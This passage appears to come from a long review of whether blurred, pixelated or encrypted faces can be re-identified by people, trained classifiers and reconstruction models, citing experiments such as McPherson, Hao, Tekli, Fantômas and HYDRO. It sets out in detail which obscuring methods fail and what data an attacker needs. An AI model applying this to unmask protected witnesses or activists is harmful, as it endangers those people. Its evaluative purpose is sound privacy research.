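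Viewers who don't know the person do much worse. In *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching* (2013), Bindemann, Attard and colleagues asked people to compare pixelated photographs of strangers with sharp ones. Accuracy fell gradually as the blocks grew, and was close to chance when a face was 8 blocks wide. In *Matching identities of familiar and unfamiliar faces* (2001), Vicki Bruce and colleagues tested how well people could match faces from security video. Viewers who personally knew the people on screen were highly accurate, while the others were very inaccurate. Seeing the faces briefly beforehand helped the unfamiliar viewers little unless they were led to think about the faces more deeply or socially.

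A blurred witness often has most to fear from acquaintances, such as an employer, a neighbour, or friends of the person they accuse, and acquaintances are also the viewers most likely to recognise them despite the blur. If a picture editor fails to recognise the witness, that is very weak evidence that a colleague would fail too.

Most of these experiments used celebrities, but the results probably apply to acquaintances as well. *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) reports that masking was about equally effective for both groups, though this may have depended on which acquaintances the researchers chose. The strongest masking made voices unrecognisable, but viewers could still recognise some faces. Demanet and colleagues suspect that clothing helps viewers identify acquaintances more than celebrities, because people know what their friends usually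 wear.

*Face search in CCTV surveillance* reports that experiments disagree about whether movement helps people learn new faces, but show much more consistently that it helps them recognise familiar ones, especially in poor images. According to *Consistent Eye Movement Patterns in Static and Dynamic Face Recognition*, the two main explanations are that movement may reveal a face's three-dimensional shape and that people may remember how a particular person smiles and talks. Neither cue depends on fine detail, so an acquaintance can probably recognise someone more easily from a blurred video interview than from a single frame of it.

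### Networks trained on obscured faces

Software can also identify faces that human viewers cannot. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) argued that human viewers should no longer be the standard for judging whether a picture hides its contents. They trained a neural network on faces obscured in the same way as the target, as Newton and colleagues had done with Eigenfaces in their parrot test. The network finds useful features during training, so nobody has to work out which ones survived.

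McPherson and colleagues first tested YouTube's face-blurring tool, which YouTube introduced in 2012 and suggested using to share protest footage without exposing the activists. The researchers used the AT&T collection, which has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people, and set aside two photographs of each person for testing. They didn't know how the tool worked, so they uploaded videos that showed each face for one second followed by a second of white, had YouTube blur the faces, and extracted frames from the result. A network trained on these frames identified the person in 57.75% of the test frames, and the right name was among its top five predictions 85.75% of the time. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, and a network trained and tested on the clear photographs was right 95% of the time.

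The researchers report that they could not identify the blurred faces. But the network had trained on eight named photographs of each of the 40 people, whom the researchers presumably did not know. The experiment shows that a trained network can identify blurred faces better than strangers can, but it doesn't show whether the network can do better than friends of the people pictured.

A larger test by McPherson and colleagues used the 66,033 photographs they could download from FaceScrub, the collection of 530 celebrities. They kept ten photographs of each person for testing and trained on the rest, about 115 each on average. They converted every face to a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels and trained a separate network for each way of obscuring it.

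| How the FaceScrub faces were obscured | First guess correct | Right name among first five guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not obscured | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| Pixelation, 4×4-pixel blocks | 69.9% | 82.1% |
| Pixelation, 8×8-pixel blocks | 65.3% | 79.1% |
| Pixelation, 16×16-pixel blocks | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| P3, threshold 20 | 40.0% | 58.4% |
| P3, threshold 10 | 31.2% | 51.3% |
| P3, threshold 1 | 17.4% | 34.8% |
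| Random guessing | 0.19% | 0.94% |

The largest blocks reduced the network's accuracy by only 18 percentage points. At that size, each picture still had 14 blocks across the face and 14 down, or 196 grey values. This is finer than the 10-block pixelation in Lander and colleagues' study, where viewers named 55% of the famous people, though those viewers could also see hair and shoulders.

At the same block size, the smaller AT&T pictures had only about 6 by 7 blocks, yet the network identified 96.25% of them. It identified 95% of the clear pictures, but the difference is a single photograph because the test set held only 80. The result shows that 42 grey values can be enough to tell 40 people apart, but not how many people they could distinguish in a larger group.

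McPherson and colleagues used the same simple network design for clear and obscured faces, and expected a more advanced or specialised one to do better. Results on clear faces support this. Their network scored 75.5%, while three years later Hao and colleagues reached between 84% and 89% on clear photographs from the same collection.

### Hiding part of the image file

The P3 rows in the table refer to Privacy-Preserving Photo Sharing, a system designed to let people store photographs on a social network while hiding the content from the company. It works on the JPEG coefficients, which give the amount of each of 64 patterns in a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The first coefficient represents the block's average brightness, and the others finer and finer variations.

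P3 is based on the assumption that the large coefficients carry most of the information. It moves the first coefficient of every block, and any other whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold, into an encrypted file. The threshold value replaces them in the public picture. Suppose a block begins with the coefficients 310, −42, 15, −6 and 3, and the threshold is 20. In McPherson and colleagues' version of the software, the public picture holds 20, 20, 15, −6 and 3. A friend with the key can restore the first two numbers, while everyone else sees an image missing most of its light and shade.

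The designers of P3 recommended thresholds between 10 and 20. They concluded that the system protected privacy because standard face detection and recognition software found nothing useful in the public pictures. These tests only showed that P3 worked against attackers who had not adapted their software to it. The small coefficients remain in the public picture, and rough outlines of the faces are still visible at a threshold of 20. After training on such pictures, the network identified 40% of the celebrities.

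At the most protective setting, a threshold of 1, the five coefficients above would all become 1, leaving little more than a record of which patterns occur in the block. The network still identified 17.4% of faces from pictures protected this way, about 90 times the rate expected from guessing.

Scrambling, a related method, keeps every coefficient in the public picture but reverses the signs of some, chosen at random. The example block might become −310, −42, −15, 6 and 3. The only secret is the random seed, a number the owner's software uses to work out which signs to change back. The picture looks like nonsense, but the size of every coefficient is unchanged, so the strength of each pattern at each point of the face can still be read from the file.

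### Eight methods and three levels of knowledge

Hao and colleagues compared P3 and scrambling with six other methods. Three were traditional: Gaussian blur, pixelation and median blur, which gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood. The other three were k-same, which replaces each face with an average of similar faces, and two related methods, k-same-net and UP-GAN, which use neural networks to generate artificial faces.

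For the identification test, they split each FaceScrub celebrity's photographs into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They resized the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and trained two widely used network designs, VGG19 and ResNet50, to identify which of the 530 celebrities each picture showed. The table shows the results for VGG19 at the three levels of attacker knowledge. The number after each traditional method is the width, in pixels, of its blocks or of the area it uses to calculate each new pixel.

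| Method | Trained on clear faces only | Also trained on other methods | Also trained on the same method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not obscured | 83.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Gaussian blur, 15 | 10.6% | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| Gaussian blur, 35 | 0.7% | 15.2% | 81.1% |
| Median blur, 35 | 1.1% | 21.3% | 80.5% |
| Pixelation, 5 | 5.5% | 40.8% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation, 15 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 65.1% |
| Pixelation, 25 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 46.1% |
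| Pixelation, 35 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 67.8% |
| Scrambling | 0.2% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| k-same | 1.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| k-same-net | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| UP-GAN | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

With the heaviest Gaussian blur, the network's accuracy rose from 0.7% to 81.1%, close to its score on clear faces, after it trained on images blurred this way. ResNet50's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 79.8%. Anyone who tested this blur only with a recogniser that hadn't trained on blurred faces would have concluded that it hid identities almost perfectly.

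An attacker can train a network to identify blurred faces without examples of the same blur. ResNet50 identified 43% of the most heavily blurred faces after training on clear, median-blurred and pixelated ones. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the similar effects of the two kinds of blur. Training on blurred faces was almost no help with coarse pixelation, probably because a network trained only on smooth images hasn't learned to identify faces made up of large squares.

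The coarsest pixelation reduced each face to nine distinct pixel values. VGG19 still identified 37.3% of these pictures, about 200 times the rate expected from guessing, and ResNet50 identified 32.3%. These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its text gives both networks scores above 50%. Nine values cannot describe the shape of a nose or an eye, but they may reflect the brightness of the hair, skin and background. That would help with celebrities whose hairstyle and lighting are similar from one press photograph to the next. If so, the networks would do much worse with a new photograph taken in a different place.

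Scrambling gave almost no protection against a network trained on scrambled pictures, which surprised Hao and colleagues. This is probably because a network can learn to ignore the positive and negative signs of the patterns and rely on their strength. The k-same methods were the most resistant, but the 5% identification rate for the original version was still about 26 times the rate of guessing.

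The "heaviest" Gaussian blur in this test was fairly light. By Hao and colleagues' formula, its standard deviation was about 5 pixels on a picture 128 pixels wide. At that strength, brightness patterns that repeat every 15 or 20 pixels easily survive the rounding of pixel values, so the file still records the position of the eyes, the width of the mouth and the line of the hair. The smaller blur that Mahloujifar and colleagues applied to digits, a setting taken from earlier work on publishing photographs with blurred faces, would have a radius of 18 pixels on a picture this size. The 81.1% is strong evidence against light blurring, but it may not apply to a blur more than three times as strong.

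### Matching an obscured face to a clear one

Hao and colleagues also ran a verification test. They trained both network designs with ArcFace, then compared the embeddings of obscured faces with those of clear ones. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Trained on clear faces only: VGG19, ResNet50 | Also trained on the same method: VGG19, ResNet50 |
|---|---:|---:|
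| Not obscured | 0.984, 0.979 | 0.984, 0.978 |
| Gaussian blur, 35 | 0.561, 0.623 | 0.963, 0.963 |
| Median blur, 35 | 0.535, 0.573 | 0.804, 0.954 |
| Pixelation, 15 | 0.504, 0.518 | 0.889, 0.917 |
| Pixelation, 35 | 0.503, 0.505 | 0.591, 0.780 |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.501, 0.501 | 0.878, 0.947 |
| Scrambling | 0.503, 0.515 | 0.954, 0.966 |
| k-same | 0.528, 0.519 | 0.648, 0.662 |
| k-same-net | 0.553, 0.554 | 0.511, 0.550 |
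| UP-GAN | 0.554, 0.554 | 0.511, 0.520 |

Training on the right kind of image again accounted for most of the improvement. For the heaviest Gaussian blur, it raised VGG19's AUC from 0.561 to 0.963. An AUC of 0.963 is very useful for checking whether a face belongs to one suspected person, but much less useful for searching a gallery. On average, about 20 strangers would rank above the right person in a gallery of 530 people, and about 37,000 in a gallery of a million.

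The choice of network matters a good deal for the coarsest pixelation. VGG19 reached only 0.591, which would suggest that the method protects fairly well, but ResNet50 reached 0.780 on the same task. The lower score therefore reflects VGG19's limits as well as the information left in the picture, and a later design might extract more than ResNet50 did. Hao and colleagues conclude that the choice of network doesn't affect their findings, which is true of the broad pattern but not of the coarsest pixelation.

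Despite this low AUC, VGG19 identified 37.3% of these coarsely pixelated faces in the identification test, where it only had to match a pixelated picture to other pixelated pictures with the same name. For verification, it had to give nine coarse squares nearly the same embedding as a sharp photograph. An attacker who can pixelate a collection of named photographs may therefore do better by training a classifier on them than by comparing the obscured face with clear portraits.

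### What the attackers already had

The high scores depend on help that many attackers would not have. The identification experiments were closed-set tests, meaning that every obscured face belonged to someone in a known group. McPherson and colleagues' 57.6% accuracy among 530 known people therefore does not show how often a network could name a random person in the street.

The attackers also had many labelled photographs of each target. Hao and colleagues trained on an average of about 120 per person. McPherson and colleagues consider such a collection realistic for the operator of a social network, who may want to know which users appear in an obscured picture. Collecting that many photographs of a celebrity is also realistic. A stranger trying to identify a witness would first need to suspect a particular person, and would then find it much harder to gather 120 photographs of them.

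Hao and colleagues present their verification test as the more realistic one, because a recogniser that compares faces can handle people outside its training data. But they divided FaceScrub by photograph, not by person, so the test pairs showed the same 530 people the networks had trained on. ArcFace training groups each person's photographs around a centre, which makes new photographs of the same celebrity easier to match. Measuring success on strangers would have required keeping some people out of the training data, as the researchers did in their separate reconstruction test. The AUC of 0.963 therefore does not show that a network could match a blurred face to someone it had never seen. It may well be able to, but probably less accurately.

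In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues measured how much identifying a blurred face depends on knowing who the candidates are. They gathered 60 photographs of each of 854 celebrities, reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Relative to picture size, this is about twice as strong as Hao and colleagues' heaviest blur. They trained networks on 55 blurred photographs of each known person, plus a category called "others", and tested them on the remaining five.

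The network re-identified 81 people when the attacker knew 100 of the 854 names, and 692 (81%) when the attacker knew all 854. An attacker who first restored the faces and then used a recogniser trained on clear photographs re-identified only 135. The blurred pictures were of the same quality throughout, so the number of people at risk depended mainly on how many names and photographs the attacker had collected.

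The 81% needs careful reading, because Tekli and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the network recognised at least two of their five test photographs. If all photographs were equally difficult and the errors independent, a network that was right half the time would pass this test for

$$1-0.5^5-5\times0.5^5\approx 81\%$$

of people. The second term is the chance of recognising none of the five photographs, and the third is the chance of recognising exactly one. Real photographs differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the accuracy on a single blurred picture was well below 81%. The count also leaves out false alarms, in which the network gives a known person's name to a stranger. For a police search, these could matter more than the successes.

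Tekli and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact strength of the blur. In a further test with 100 people, they obscured the target photographs with seven strengths of blur, using windows from 19 to 55 pixels wide. A network trained on clear photographs and the strongest blur was right 46% of the time on average, compared with 36% when it was trained on the strongest blur alone. With training on a weaker blur, accuracy declined steadily as the blur in the target photographs became stronger, but it did not collapse. Keeping the blur setting secret therefore gives a publisher only a little protection.

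Mahloujifar and colleagues criticise the early neural-network results more broadly, describing the data as small and "somewhat toy", with only a handful of possible answers and fairly fine pixelation. This is fair for the handwritten digits and the 40 AT&T faces, and partly fair for FaceScrub, where McPherson and colleagues' largest blocks still left 196 values. But it doesn't apply to all the evidence, since Hao and colleagues' network had 530 possible answers and only nine pixel values, and was still right more than a third of the time.

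### Pixelated faces and a ready-made recogniser

Someone who doesn't have time to train a network might try an existing recogniser. Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (*FairDeFace*, 2025) tested this by using a ready-made version of ArcFace on photographs of 800 people in one collection and 600 in another. They pixelated the faces at a level they give as 1/16 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which appears to match the 16-pixel blocks used by McPherson and colleagues.

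In the verification test, the attacker compared each pixelated face with its original photograph. ArcFace matched only 7% of these pairs, but it matched about 83% of pairs of clear photographs of the same person. Part of the difficulty may be in detection, the first step of recognition, because a standard face detector found a face in only 46% of the pixelated pictures.

A recogniser that is newer and better on clear faces is not necessarily better on pixelated ones. In Newton and colleagues' naive test two decades earlier, Eigenfaces matched 99% of pixelated portraits to their originals. The two tests used different pictures and quite possibly different block sizes, so 99% and 7% are not directly comparable. But Eigenfaces compares broad patterns of light and dark, which pixelation largely preserves, while a modern network may depend on detail that pixelation removes.

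Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains on pixelated photographs. They ran clear and pixelated photographs of every candidate through ArcFace and used the embeddings to train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between groups of points. When tested on new pixelated photographs of the same people, it failed 99% of the time. It failed 96% of the time when the attacker knew the person's sex and ethnic group, which narrowed the choice to 100 people. With clear photographs, the same procedure failed roughly 16% of the time.

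The researchers believe the protection comes from the size of the blocks. This is doubtful, since McPherson and colleagues' networks identified 57.6% of faces at what seems to be the same setting. A more likely explanation is that the attacker in the 2025 test adapted only the last step. The support vector machine could learn from pixelated faces, but the network that produced the embeddings had been trained for other images and was not retrained. If that network gives two people's pixelated faces almost the same 512 numbers, no later classifier can separate them, even when the pictures are different enough to tell apart. McPherson and colleagues trained every layer of their network on pixelated images, so it could learn to keep those differences.

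Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. McPherson and colleagues had about 115 training photographs per person, while Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues had at most 20 originals, some of them of poor quality. Retraining ArcFace on the 2025 collections would show how much each factor matters. The computing power for this is easy to rent, as McPherson and colleagues did from Amazon in 2016 to train their FaceScrub networks, but labelled photographs of the right people are harder to obtain.

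## Can a reconstruction model restore an obscured face well enough to identify it?

A reconstruction model takes an obscured face and outputs a clear-looking one, which an attacker can then give to an ordinary recogniser. The model can learn from photographs of strangers, so the attacker needs only one or two clear photographs of each candidate to compare its output with. A recogniser trained on obscured faces, by contrast, needs labelled photographs of everyone it is supposed to name.

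Reconstruction models invent some of the detail in a restored face, but the result may still resemble the right person closely enough for a recogniser to pick them out of a gallery. Some researchers used to think this was hopeless. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argued that strong Gaussian blur effectively removes all facial detail, and that models which enlarge low-resolution faces cannot reveal the true face because they only invent a plausible version.

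### How the test works

Researchers usually test this in five steps:

1. They collect clear photographs of many people and divide the collection by person, so that nobody appears in both the training group and the test group.
2. They obscure every photograph with the method under test, which gives them pairs of the same picture, one obscured and one clear.
3. They train the reconstruction model on the first group's pairs. The model guesses the clear picture from the obscured one, a formula measures how far the guess is from the original, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
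4. They run the trained model on the obscured pictures of the test group.
5. They give the output to a recogniser trained on clear faces, which compares it with other clear photographs of the test group.

Splitting the training and test data by person prevents the model from reproducing a face it was trained on. The gallery also has to contain different photographs from the ones the researchers obscured, because otherwise the recogniser could match the lighting or hairstyle instead of the face.

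The recogniser's accuracy on reconstructed faces is hard to interpret without its accuracy on clear photographs, which gives a realistic upper limit, and its accuracy on the obscured pictures, which gives a baseline. If reconstruction raises accuracy well above that baseline, the obscured pictures held identity information that the recogniser could not use.

### Why reconstruction helps without adding information

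A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any reconstruction can achieve. Let $P$ be the person photographed, $Y$ the obscured image and $Z$ the face that the model makes from it. Then

$$I(P;Z)\le I(P;Y),\qquad I(P;Y)=\sum_{p,y}\Pr(p,y)\,\log_2\frac{\Pr(p,y)}{\Pr(p)\Pr(y)}.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the image reveals about the person. The inequality holds for any model, however large, as long as the obscured image is its only source of information about who is in the picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a version of the same rule for pixelation, using a different measure. They showed that averaging blocks can never make two people easier to tell apart.

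Suppose a picture is equally likely to show Anna or Beth, and someone has reduced it to a single block that is either light or dark. Anna's photographs give a light block 80% of the time and Beth's 20%. The best guess is Anna for light and Beth for dark, which is right 80% of the time. The block carries 0.28 bits of the one bit of information needed to be certain who is in the picture.

An ordinary recogniser can't tell from a plain square whether the person is Anna or Beth, so it is right half the time. But a reconstruction model may have learned from photos of strangers that light squares usually come from fair-haired people. It turns a light square into a sharp portrait of a fair-haired woman and a dark square into one of a dark-haired woman. If Anna is fair and Beth is dark, the recogniser now picks Anna for the first portrait and Beth for the second. Its accuracy rises to 80% because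 the model has converted the square's brightness into hair colour, which the recogniser can use.

Further improvements to the model cannot raise the accuracy above 80%. One in five portraits will resemble the wrong woman and be as sharp as the others.

### Pix2Pix and eight ways of obscuring a face

Hao and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2019 with Pix2Pix, a general-purpose model that is trained to turn one type of image into another. Its generator network produces a clear face from the obscured one, while its discriminator network is trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones. Training penalises the generator for pixel differences from the original and for faces that the discriminator classifies as generated.

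This time the researchers divided the 530 FaceScrub celebrities by person, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They then tested how well a ResNet50 recogniser trained on clear photographs could identify the reconstructed faces. The table compares the results with those of the same network design in the earlier identification test, first without reconstruction and then after training directly on obscured faces.

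| Method | No reconstruction, correct | After Pix2Pix, correct | Recogniser trained on obscured faces, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian blur, 15 | 21.9% | 70.7% | 84.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 35 | 0.9% | 36.7% | 79.8% |
| Median blur, 35 | 1.4% | 10.2% | 79.8% |
| Pixelation, 5 | 20.8% | 43.9% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation, 15 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Pixelation, 35 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 32.3% |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.2% | 33.9% | 57.9% |
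| Scrambling | 0.2% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| k-same | 1.2% | 0.5% | 6.3% |

Reconstruction with Pix2Pix raised recognition accuracy from 0.9% to 36.7% for faces under the heaviest Gaussian blur, even though the model had never trained on the people pictured. With the coarsest pixelation, only 0.6% of reconstructed faces were correctly identified. The blurred images still contained the broad shapes of the face, which Pix2Pix could sharpen, but each pixelated image contained only nine pixel values.

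The right-hand column is higher in every row, but the tests divided the data differently. The recognisers in that column had trained on many obscured photographs of the people they had to name. Some of the 43-point gap for the heaviest blur comes from this training, so the gap doesn't measure how much identity information Pix2Pix failed to use.

The comparison by Tekli and colleagues was fairer because it tested both approaches on the same people. Reconstruction followed by ordinary recognition re-identified only about a fifth as many people as the recogniser trained on blurred faces, even though the reconstruction model had trained on ten pairs of clear and blurred photographs of every person the attacker knew. Tekli and colleagues attribute the gap to the ordinary recogniser having trained on clear photographs rather than reconstructed ones. Reconstruction quality hardly changed as the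 number of people the attacker knew increased, so the ten pairs per person seem to have helped little.

A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a face is anonymous. A recogniser trained on the most coarsely pixelated pictures identified about a third of the celebrities, even though that pixelation looked almost perfectly safe when tested with Pix2Pix alone. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which includes attempts to redraw faces from embeddings, also warns that negative results do not prove privacy, because the outcome depends on the generative model and the computing budget. A successful reconstruction of people who were new to the model is much stronger evidence because, by the data processing inequality, the information that identified them must have been in the obscured pictures.

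### Fifteen methods and one network

Hao and colleagues showed that reconstruction sometimes works, but did not explain why. Todt and colleagues designed *Fantômas* to find out, and kept their network simple so that they could interpret the results.

They distinguish inversion from filling in, which they call reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation that obscured the image, and can in principle be perfect. Filling in adds missing detail based on what faces usually look like. For example, the colour of one eye is normally a good guide to the colour of the other. The search that Mahloujifar and colleagues used on blurred images relies only on inversion, because it involves no training on faces, while a trained model uses both processes.

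Todt and colleagues used the 5,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. They trained on 4,500, tested on 300, and reserved 200 for methods that blend a face with other people's. Each person had about 27 photographs, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with the eyes level. Four ready-made recognisers, including ArcFace, compared the reconstructed faces with clear photographs of the 300 test people. A random guess would be right 0.33% of the time.

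| What the method does | Methods tested | Recognition after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranges the picture in a fixed order | Block permutation, pixel relocation | Almost as accurate as on clear faces |
| Covers, averages or adds noise to the picture | Bar over the eyes, Gaussian blur, pixelation, Gaussian noise | Partly restored |
| Makes tiny changes that mislead recognisers, or adds a transparent overlay | Fawkes, k-RTIO | At least partly restored |
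| Alters pixels at random, with a mathematical privacy guarantee | DP Pix, DP Snow, DP Samp | From almost complete for DP Snow to very little improvement for DP Samp |
| Averages the face with similar faces (k-anonymity) | k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen | At most 15% correct |
| Replaces the face with an artificial one (synthesis) | DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | At most 15% correct |

Block permutation cuts the picture into 49 square tiles and shuffles them in the same way for every photograph. An ordinary recogniser cannot use the result, but no information is lost, so a reconstruction model only has to reverse the shuffle. Todt and colleagues included block permutation as an easy check on their method, and Pix2Pix failed it.

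The reason is that Pix2Pix consists of convolutional layers, which calculate each output from a small neighbourhood of the input. They are good at sharpening an edge, but unshuffling may mean moving a tile from the top left corner to the bottom right. A linear layer has no such restriction. It calculates each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs,

$$z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,$$

so it can undo a shuffle by giving a weight of 1 to the place where a value came from and 0 to everywhere else.

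A linear layer, however, needs a lot of memory. Connecting each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture to every output would take about 22.7 billion weights. The researchers therefore used convolutional layers to halve the picture's width and height twice, followed by a single linear layer and then further layers to enlarge the result. Accuracy on shuffled faces came close to the level for clear ones, but when the linear layer was left out, the network failed as Pix2Pix had. The linear layer also improved the results for pixelation and for the bar over the eyes.

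Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible. Todt and colleagues count a method as partly reversible if reconstruction makes people easier to recognise, even if the network doesn't recover the true face. Recognition accuracy after reconstruction averaged 49.2% across all 15 methods and three of the recognisers.

The settings were also fairly mild. Pixelation left a grid of 16 by 16 blocks. The blur had a standard deviation of about 4.7 pixels, by the formula that common image software uses. Relative to picture size, that is only about half as strong as Hao and colleagues' heaviest blur. With coarser pixelation or stronger blur, the count might have been lower.

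The four exceptions did not hide everyone. An accuracy of 15% would still be 45 times the rate of guessing among 300 people. But these methods replace much of the original face or mix it with others, so inversion can recover little of it and filling in produces someone else's face.

DP Snow performed badly despite its mathematical guarantee, which applies to two images that differ in one pixel, while two people's faces differ in thousands. The method turns a random half of the pixels grey. The remaining pixels still show fine detail across the whole face, and because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, the network could fill in most of the gaps correctly.

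### Does reconstruction beat recognition without it?

Todt and colleagues found that reconstructing the face first worked better than parrot recognition for most of the 15 methods. In parrot recognition, the gallery photographs are obscured too. This finding seems to contradict that of Tekli and colleagues, whose recogniser did far better without reconstruction.

The likely explanation is the kind of recogniser. Todt and colleagues put obscured pictures in the gallery but used networks already trained on clear faces, whereas Tekli and colleagues trained their network on blurred ones. Reconstruction probably suits an attacker who has a fixed recogniser and few photographs of each candidate. An attacker who has dozens of labelled photographs per person and can train a network does better to train it on the obscured faces without reconstructing them.

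Todt and colleagues also compared their network with standard tools for removing blur. The tools made blurred faces easier to recognise, but the network and Pix2Pix helped more. The researchers attribute such results to training, since many standard tools are meant for any photograph, while the network and Pix2Pix were trained only on faces.

The software usually did better than people, but often not by much. The researchers asked 98 volunteers whether an obscured photograph and a clear one showed the same person, and had three recognisers judge the same pairs after reconstruction. For most methods, the software's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed matches and false ones, was within 0.15 of the volunteers'. The big exception was block permutation, where the volunteers saw a jumble of tiles. Each method had only eight pairs, so the small differences are not reliable.

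### Training on the wrong faces or the wrong method

To learn how much an attacker needs to know, Todt and colleagues trained their network on DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated faces, and tested it on the real people in CelebA. It still worked well against most methods of obscuring faces, so an attacker can train a reconstruction model without photographs of real people. The result also suggests that the network mostly learns how a method changes faces in general, since it can't have memorised anyone in the test.

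A mismatch in the obscuring method was much more harmful. The researchers blurred faces with a window 29 pixels wide and tried to restore them with networks trained on other alterations. Training on windows of 21, 25, 33 or 37 pixels reduced accuracy, and larger differences in size reduced it more. Results were worst when the network had trained on a different method, such as noise or pixelation. But an attacker can usually see whether a face is blurred or pixelated, and then try several settings.

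### When a guess is worse than a gap

Reconstruction did worse than parrot recognition, and hardly better than using the obscured pictures unchanged, for four methods: the bar over the eyes, k-Same-Eigen and the two synthesis methods. All four remove large parts of the face. Todt and colleagues conclude that a recogniser does better with no information about a region than with wrong information.

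Their training makes these models likely to produce wrong information. Suppose that, among all faces that fit the visible part of a picture, a covered pixel has the value 40 in half and 120 in the other half. If training penalises squared error, the best prediction is 80, which is always wrong by 40 and so has a squared error of 1,600. Predicting 40 or 120 gives a squared error of zero half the time and 6,400 the other half, or 3,200 on average. The model therefore learns to predict 80, a value that none of these faces has. Over the whole eye region, this produces soft, average eyes.

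A discriminator like the one in Pix2Pix discourages such averages, because real eyes don't look like that, and pushes the model towards one of the sharp alternatives. The result looks much better but is wrong half the time. Whether the invented eyes are averaged or sharp, the recogniser uses them as evidence about the person. A black bar over the eyes doesn't favour any candidate if the gallery photos have the same bar.

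### Why a good-looking result may show the wrong person

Researchers often measure a reconstruction by its pixel error, the average squared difference from the original picture. In Hao and colleagues' test, methods with similar pixel errors had very different identification rates. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the error was 0.013 for P3 and 0.014 for pixelation with 15-pixel blocks, but the recogniser named 33.9% of the P3 faces and 4.3% of the pixelated ones. Median blur with a 25-pixel window and pixelation with 5-pixel blocks both had an error of 0.004, but the recogniser named 15.2% of the blurred faces and 43.9% of the pixelated ones.

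Pixel error gives every pixel equal weight, whether or not it helps identify the person. Brightening a whole photograph by 30 grey levels on a 0–255 scale produces an error of about 0.014 but leaves the person recognisable. If the eye region covers 5% of the picture and differs from the original by 60 levels, the error is only about 0.003, but the eyes may now look like someone else's.

More elaborate measures give conflicting results. Tekli and colleagues obscured 370 celebrity faces in four ways, reconstructed them and compared how well each method had protected them. Motion blur ranked best by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark. Covering random pixels in black ranked best by the distance between embeddings, and Gaussian blur ranked best by a recogniser's confidence in the correct name. A claim that one method resists reconstruction better than another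 may therefore depend on the measure.

Realism is also a poor guide to whether a reconstruction shows the right person. *DecoyFace* (2026) presents a way to protect face images for recognition systems, and compares it with older protections by trying to reconstruct the faces. With four of the older methods, nearly all the reconstructions were plausible faces and nearly all matched the original person. With DecoyFace, between 98.72% and 99.88% were plausible faces, but they tended to match a different person. DecoyFace is designed to do this, so an ordinary blur would not mislead an attacker as consistently.

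### Training a model to restore identity

If identity is the goal, training can reward it directly. Todt and colleagues had trained their network to maximise structural similarity, and suggested that a measure of identity might work better. Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, trained reconstruction models this way. For an original face $x$, its altered version $x_d$ and the model $R$, they minimised

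$$L=5\,\bigl(1-\cos(E(x),E(R(x_d)))\bigr)+5\,\lVert R(x_d)-x\rVert_1+L_{\text{perceptual}}.$$

In the first term, $E$ gives a face's ArcFace embedding, so the term is small when the original and the reconstruction have similar embeddings. The second term measures pixel differences, and the third compares features that another network extracts from the two pictures.

Rosberg and colleagues tested these models on faces disguised by editing software. The software keeps the expression, pose and gaze direction, but the result looks like a clear photograph of somebody else. After reconstruction, five recognisers searched for the original person in a collection of video frames. The table gives their average success at two false match rates.

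| Method | False match rate 1 in 1,000 | False match rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 79% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

These results limit what one can conclude from the 15% ceiling in *Fantômas*. DeepPrivacy removes the original face before it draws a new one, whereas the first five methods in the table work from the original face and can leave traces of it in the new one. These traces are too faint to see but regular enough for a model to learn. Todt and colleagues left out two other synthesis methods because they expected the same results as for DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. After the 2026 results, this assumption looks risky for any method that edits a face instead of removing it first.

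The percentages probably overstate success outside the laboratory. The collection held ten frames from each video, so a correct match could be another frame of the same recording. Training a model using ArcFace and then testing it with similar recognisers is also risky, because the model may learn to produce the right embedding without reconstructing the right face. At the stricter false match rate, ArcFace identified 84% of the people disguised with FIVA, while the older recogniser FaceNet identified 4%. FaceNet did worse on all the methods at that rate, so much of the difference may be due to FaceNet being a weaker recogniser.

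Rosberg and colleagues report that the faces restored from FIVA and RiDDLE looked less like the originals than those from most other methods, but still contained enough information for an accurate match. A reconstruction can therefore identify someone even if it doesn't look much like them.

### Diffusion models and the attacker's own photographs

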